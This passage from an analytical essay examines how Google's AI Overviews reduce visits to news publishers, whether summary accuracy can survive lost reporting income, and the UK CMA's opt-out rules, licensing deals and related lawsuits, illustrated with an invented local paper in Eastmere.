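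Some of the remaining visits may also have nothing to do with checking. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made 0.37 clicks per search when an overview appeared, and only about 7% of those clicks were on links inside the overview. If people checked answers only through those links and then stopped checking, websites would lose about 0.03 clicks per search, roughly a tenth of the 0.25 that the overviews had already removed. The loss could be larger, because a reader who doubts an overview can also click on an ordinary result below it, and nobody recorded why people clicked on those results.

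### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments measured how accuracy affects visits to news sites. Li and Aral used questions about public affairs and measured clicks, but kept the text of the answers the same. The experiments with consistently wrong assistants varied accuracy but measured persuasion and trust.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists two experiments from other fields. In one, an AI occasionally gave car buyers wrong information, and the researchers measured how far the buyers searched and whether they made good choices. In the other, some medical students saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the researchers measured whether the students took its diagnostic advice. A person choosing a car or a diagnosis has much more at stake than most casual news readers, so they would probably check more carefully.

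Researchers could run a better test with Agarwal and Sen's browser extension. They could show one group Google's overviews unchanged and another group the same overviews with the errors corrected. They would tell half of each group how accurate its overviews were, then count everyone's visits to news sites over several months. Browsing records from before the experiment would identify the casual readers.

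Only the error argument predicts that casual readers told their overviews are more accurate will visit news sites less often than those told theirs contain more errors. Among readers who weren't told anything, comparing those with more accurate overviews to those with less accurate ones would show whether readers notice better accuracy on their own.

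## Whether accurate summaries can last if news sites lose visits

Some observers think AI summaries can't replace news sites for long, because the summaries depend on reporting that visits to those sites help to pay for. Their argument has four steps:

1. A summary of a new event needs someone to have reported the event.
2. When readers stop at the summary, the publisher that did the reporting loses income.
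3. With less income, publishers do less reporting.
4. With less reporting to retrieve, summaries of the news get worse.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say this loop could happen over time, but nobody seems to have tested the whole loop. The evidence is fairly good for the first step, mixed for the second and thin for the other two.

### Summaries need reporters

A model has to find a page that mentions Thursday's council vote in Eastmere before it can summarise the vote. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots' mistakes about the day's news mostly came from failing to find the right details, rarely from misreading the right page. Accuracy on new events therefore depends heavily on whether a good page exists and whether the search finds it.

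Journalists don't write all of those pages. Councils publish minutes, police forces publish statements and sports leagues publish scores. If the Eastmere paper closed, a summary could still take the pool's closing date from the council's website, but that site probably wouldn't mention that a councillor's brother had won the repair contract.

### From lost visits to lost income

How much income a publisher loses depends on how it earns its money. The table applies the earlier traffic estimates, at the higher trigger rate of 41%, to three invented publishers. Without overviews, the national newspaper and the broadcaster would each get 30% of their visits from search, and the Eastmere paper would get 50%.

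| Publisher | Visits lost | Share of income that depends on visits | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper with many subscribers | 4.9% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Eastmere's local paper | 8.2% | 80% | 6.6% |
| Public broadcaster | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |

Some publishers describe much larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). This worst-case figure measures clicks per appearance in search results, not income, and DMG Media was also asking the regulator to act against Google.

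Subscriptions protect a newspaper for a while, because existing subscribers keep paying even when casual readers stay on Google. But some occasional visitors eventually subscribe, and Agarwal and Sen add that visits help publishers build a relationship with readers and learn what they want. Subscription income would therefore probably fall too, but later than advertising income.

Public broadcasters are even better protected, because those with guaranteed public funding can keep reporting however few people visit their websites. But politicians may become less willing to fund them if the public seldom uses them directly.

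Subscriptions could also make summaries worse, even if newspapers report as much as before. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep its best stories out of AI answers, since readers are less likely to pay for stories they can get free on Google.

### From lost income to less reporting

Newspapers cut many reporting jobs when they lost print advertising, so a large enough loss of online income would surely have a similar effect. But no study seems to have shown that AI summaries have reduced the number of reporters or stories.

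The closest evidence is about unpaid writers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found people participated less and asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, after ChatGPT appeared. Another study they cite found that recent and popular Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, with weaker evidence that people edited them less.

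These results suggest that people may contribute less to a website once an AI can answer the same questions. They don't show how a newspaper would respond to losing 7% of its income, because the volunteers were never paid. Activity on Reddit increased after AI Overviews appeared, so the effect varies even among volunteers.

Newspapers also tend to cut whole jobs. If the Eastmere paper has four reporters, 6.6% of its newsroom budget is about a quarter of one salary. The paper might absorb that loss for several years, until the reporter who covers the council leaves and the editor can't afford a replacement. AI answers about the council would then suddenly get worse, while the average accuracy of AI answers would hardly change.

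### Stories with only one source

Most large events get far more coverage than a summary needs, so GPT-5 could answer most questions about BBC stories correctly while rarely citing the BBC. Many newspapers could each lose a reporter before answers about a general election got worse.

Suppose each outlet that covers a subject has a one in five chance of dropping it, and that the outlets decide independently. The chance that all of them drop it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, with five outlets, 4% with two, and 20% with one.

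This calculation makes investigative stories look safer than they are. Fifty websites may repeat what a newspaper discovered about the repair contract, but they would have had nothing to repeat if the newspaper hadn't spent months on the story. The number of newsrooms that do original reporting on a subject matters more than the number of pages about it, and can be much smaller.

An audit could easily miss the loss of such stories. Suzgun and colleagues wrote their questions from published articles, so an unpublished story could not produce a wrong answer in their test. People also seldom ask about events they haven't heard of. Measured accuracy could stay above 90% while the summaries covered less and less of what happens in places like Eastmere. The fourth step of the argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about how much news the summaries cover than about how often they are wrong.

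### Whether readers would come back

If summaries did get worse, the error argument implies that readers would return to news sites to check them. Those visits would bring back some income, and summaries would stop getting worse once they were bad enough to keep some newspapers in business.

If readers choose summaries for convenience, they would keep using poor ones for quick answers, and the decline wouldn't stop in this way. The trust experiments also give little reason to expect a recovery, because people didn't lose trust in an assistant that was consistently wrong. Missing stories are even harder to notice than mistakes, since someone who never hears about the repair contract has no claim about it to check.

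### What publishers can now withhold

Publishers can try to protect their traffic by keeping their work out of the summaries. This used to be difficult because Google collected pages for its ordinary results and its AI features with the same software. The CMA's consultation paper, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), concluded in January that most publishers couldn't refuse this collection because they depended on appearing in Google Search.

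The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), has let publishers withhold their content from both Google's AI answers and the training of its models since 3 December. Google has until about 3 March 2027 to give them an efficient way to withhold individual pages.

The decision doesn't require Google to remove material that its models have already learned from, and Google may still use copies of withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets. The decision also covers only answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, although Google's own control was reaching sites around the world by the end of August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026).

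Google resisted control over individual pages. It told the CMA that such control would force it to collect pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and would give users inconsistent answers. The CMA saw no evidence that Google would need to collect pages more often.

Page-level control could make summaries more accurate. The Eastmere paper could withdraw Monday's story about the pool from summaries as soon as Thursday's vote made it out of date, and leave Thursday's story available. Google argued that it already has every incentive to fix systematic errors, because publishers can leave if it doesn't. But publishers can only respond to errors they find, and the local news company Iconic Media told the CMA that checking AI answers by hand was impossible at scale.

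Google also released its opt-out control in June before giving publishers the click figures they needed to judge it, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*. Many British publishers have nevertheless blocked Google's AI features, according to MediaCat's *Study*, which gives no number. The CMA plans to collect data on how many publishers use the controls.

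### Why leaving alone brings back few clicks

If a publisher opts out, Google can't use its pages in the summary but can usually write one from other publishers' pages. The publisher keeps its place among the ordinary results, but readers still see an answer above those results.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment makes it possible to estimate the effect. Imagine a site that gets a tenth of all clicks, both on ordinary results and on links inside overviews. For every 1,000 searches that would normally produce an overview, its visits depend on what other publishers do:

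| | Others stay in the summaries | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| The site stays in | 37 visits | 60 visits |
| The site leaves | 34 visits | 62 visits |

If the site is the only one to leave the overviews, it loses the three visits it got from their links and regains none of the 25 that the overviews took away. It regains those 25 only if every other source leaves too, because Google then has nothing to summarise. The figure of 60 is based on the assumption that Google would still write an overview from the one remaining site, and that this site would get all the clicks on the overview's links.

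Even if the others have left, the site gains only two visits by leaving too. A small payment from Google could persuade it to stay, and every other site would then be left with 34 visits. Publishers would have to act together to avoid this, but competition law usually restricts agreements between rivals to withhold what they sell. Many searches also have sources that are unlikely to leave, such as Wikipedia or a council's website.

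Some publishers have further reasons to stay. Several groups told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out. Agarwal and Sen suggest that appearing in overviews may eventually help a site's ordinary ranking, even if Google never deliberately penalises sites that leave. Southern (2026) reports in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google has started to put Top Stories, its selection of news articles, inside AI Overviews. If opting out also removes a newspaper from that selection, the newspaper will lose more than the three visits in the table.

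### What many exits would do to the answers

Agarwal and Sen mention a conjecture in recent research that AI answers would get worse if high-quality publishers withheld their work on a large scale. The CMA considered the narrower case of publishers withdrawing their pages from training. It didn't expect a significant loss of quality, because Google already has a huge index and can pay for the content it needs.

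The size of Google's index does little to keep news summaries accurate, because pages collected last year contain nothing about this morning's earthquake. Google would need new reports about the earthquake, but only from a few reliable publishers. If it lost the rest, its summary would probably still be correct, though it might have less detail or rely on weaker sources.

When a story has only one source, losing that source can be enough to make a summary wrong. If the Eastmere paper withheld its report of the vote, a summary might use an older page and give the wrong closing date. Another site could also rewrite the report and leave its own version available to Google. The CMA's rules forbid Google from getting around an opt-out by acquiring the withheld pages elsewhere, for example by paying another company to collect them, but the rewritten article belongs to the other site. The local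 paper would then lose control of its story as well as the link to it.

The publishers that would be hardest for summaries to replace don't necessarily have the most bargaining power. Google couldn't report the Eastmere vote without the local paper, but very few people search for that vote. A national newspaper appears in far more answers, but Google can usually find the same facts elsewhere. A group of local papers covering a whole country would have more bargaining power than a single local paper or a national one, if the law let them negotiate together.

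### Paying for the news

The CMA said the controls would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, replied that the rules provide no way to make money and that publishers struggle to work out what their content is worth to AI companies. The head of Britain's News Media Association, which represents publishers, called the CMA's decision a "significant step" but said fair payment would need continued political support, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

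Google has begun to pay some publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that about 400 publishers, including the *Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*, take part in its News AI licensing pilot. Google is also reportedly testing payments for material used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms are not public.

A few larger payments to news publishers are known. In 2023 Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year under the Online News Act, for links and extracts rather than AI answers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years in a deal with OpenAI, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. A local paper with four reporters is unlikely to get a deal like that.

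The earlier examples give a rough idea of what full compensation would cost. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 1,000 overviews removed about 250 visits to websites. At the invented rates of 1.5 cents of advertising and 5 cents of expected subscription income per visit, those visits were worth:

- $3.75 in advertising
- $12.50 in future subscriptions
- $16.25 altogether

A payment that replaced only advertising income would cover less than a quarter of the loss. Agarwal and Sen, who give no figures, also say licensing may replace some advertising income but not the chance to win subscribers or build a direct relationship with readers. They warn that publishers could come to depend on Google for their income, and suggest that this may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its own deal.

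Payments based on use would do little for single-source reporting. If a story about the Eastmere council contributed to 200 overviews and the paper received full compensation for each, it would earn $3.25. Visits to the story wouldn't have paid for the reporter either. Local papers have usually funded council coverage with money from more popular pages, or from readers who value the paper as a whole. To sustain such reporting, a licensing scheme would have to pay for the reporter's work even if few people asked about it, as public funding can.

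An AI company could also employ reporters or pay a news agency to cover places that newspapers have left. That reporting would no longer depend on visits to news sites. But the company would decide which councils to cover, and it might prefer subjects that many people ask about, for the same reason that newspapers prefer popular ones.

Google doesn't accept that the supply of material is in danger. "From our point of view, the web is thriving," Nick Fox told the BBC. But his claim, like Reid's figures, is about the web as a whole, not news publishers in particular.

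Google made a better argument when it told the CMA that some of the proposed rules could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals. If rules made Google's answers worse and people moved to ChatGPT, publishers could end up with fewer visits than before. In the Ipsos survey for the Association of Online Publishers, people expected to click on news links in AI Mode almost as often as after an ordinary Google search without a summary (41%), and much less often in ChatGPT. Buttle (2026) concludes in *Google may buy publishers time* that Google's version of AI search gives publishers longer to adapt.

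Publishers can reasonably object that even the better of two bad deals is unfair, because they pay for the reporting while Google decides how much of it to show and how prominently to link to it. Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links more prominent and testing page designs that lead more readers to the original articles. Unlike a licence, these changes would restore some visits, but they would also remove some of the convenience that makes people stop at the summary.

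### Whether the law will let summaries keep using news

American courts have so far left Google free to summarise the news. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to make Google offer publishers an opt-out. Radsch recounts that no publisher had testified, and that Mehta wrote "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

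Mehta has since dismissed competition claims against Google by Penske Media and the study-help company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to Abu-Fadel. These were competition cases, so they don't settle whether AI summaries infringe copyright. Agarwal and Sen think their results could be relevant to that question, because it matters in copyright law whether a new use replaces the original in the market. But their experiment doesn't show that any summary is unlawful.

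The European Commission could have more influence on what happens next. It is investigating whether Google's use of publishers' content for AI breaks competition law, and it asked publishers to comment on Google's opt-out by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, suggests that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough. Five French publishers' groups added evidence in October, and a fine could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The investigation was still open in late November, as were inquiries in Brazil and India.

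A French newspaper association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The CMA has said it will bring forward further measures on "a fair exchange of value" if its controls don't achieve one. The French complaint and the CMA's decision would both let Google keep summarising news, as long as publishers can refuse to be summarised or are paid. Regulators are therefore more likely to change the price of news in AI summaries than to remove the news altogether.
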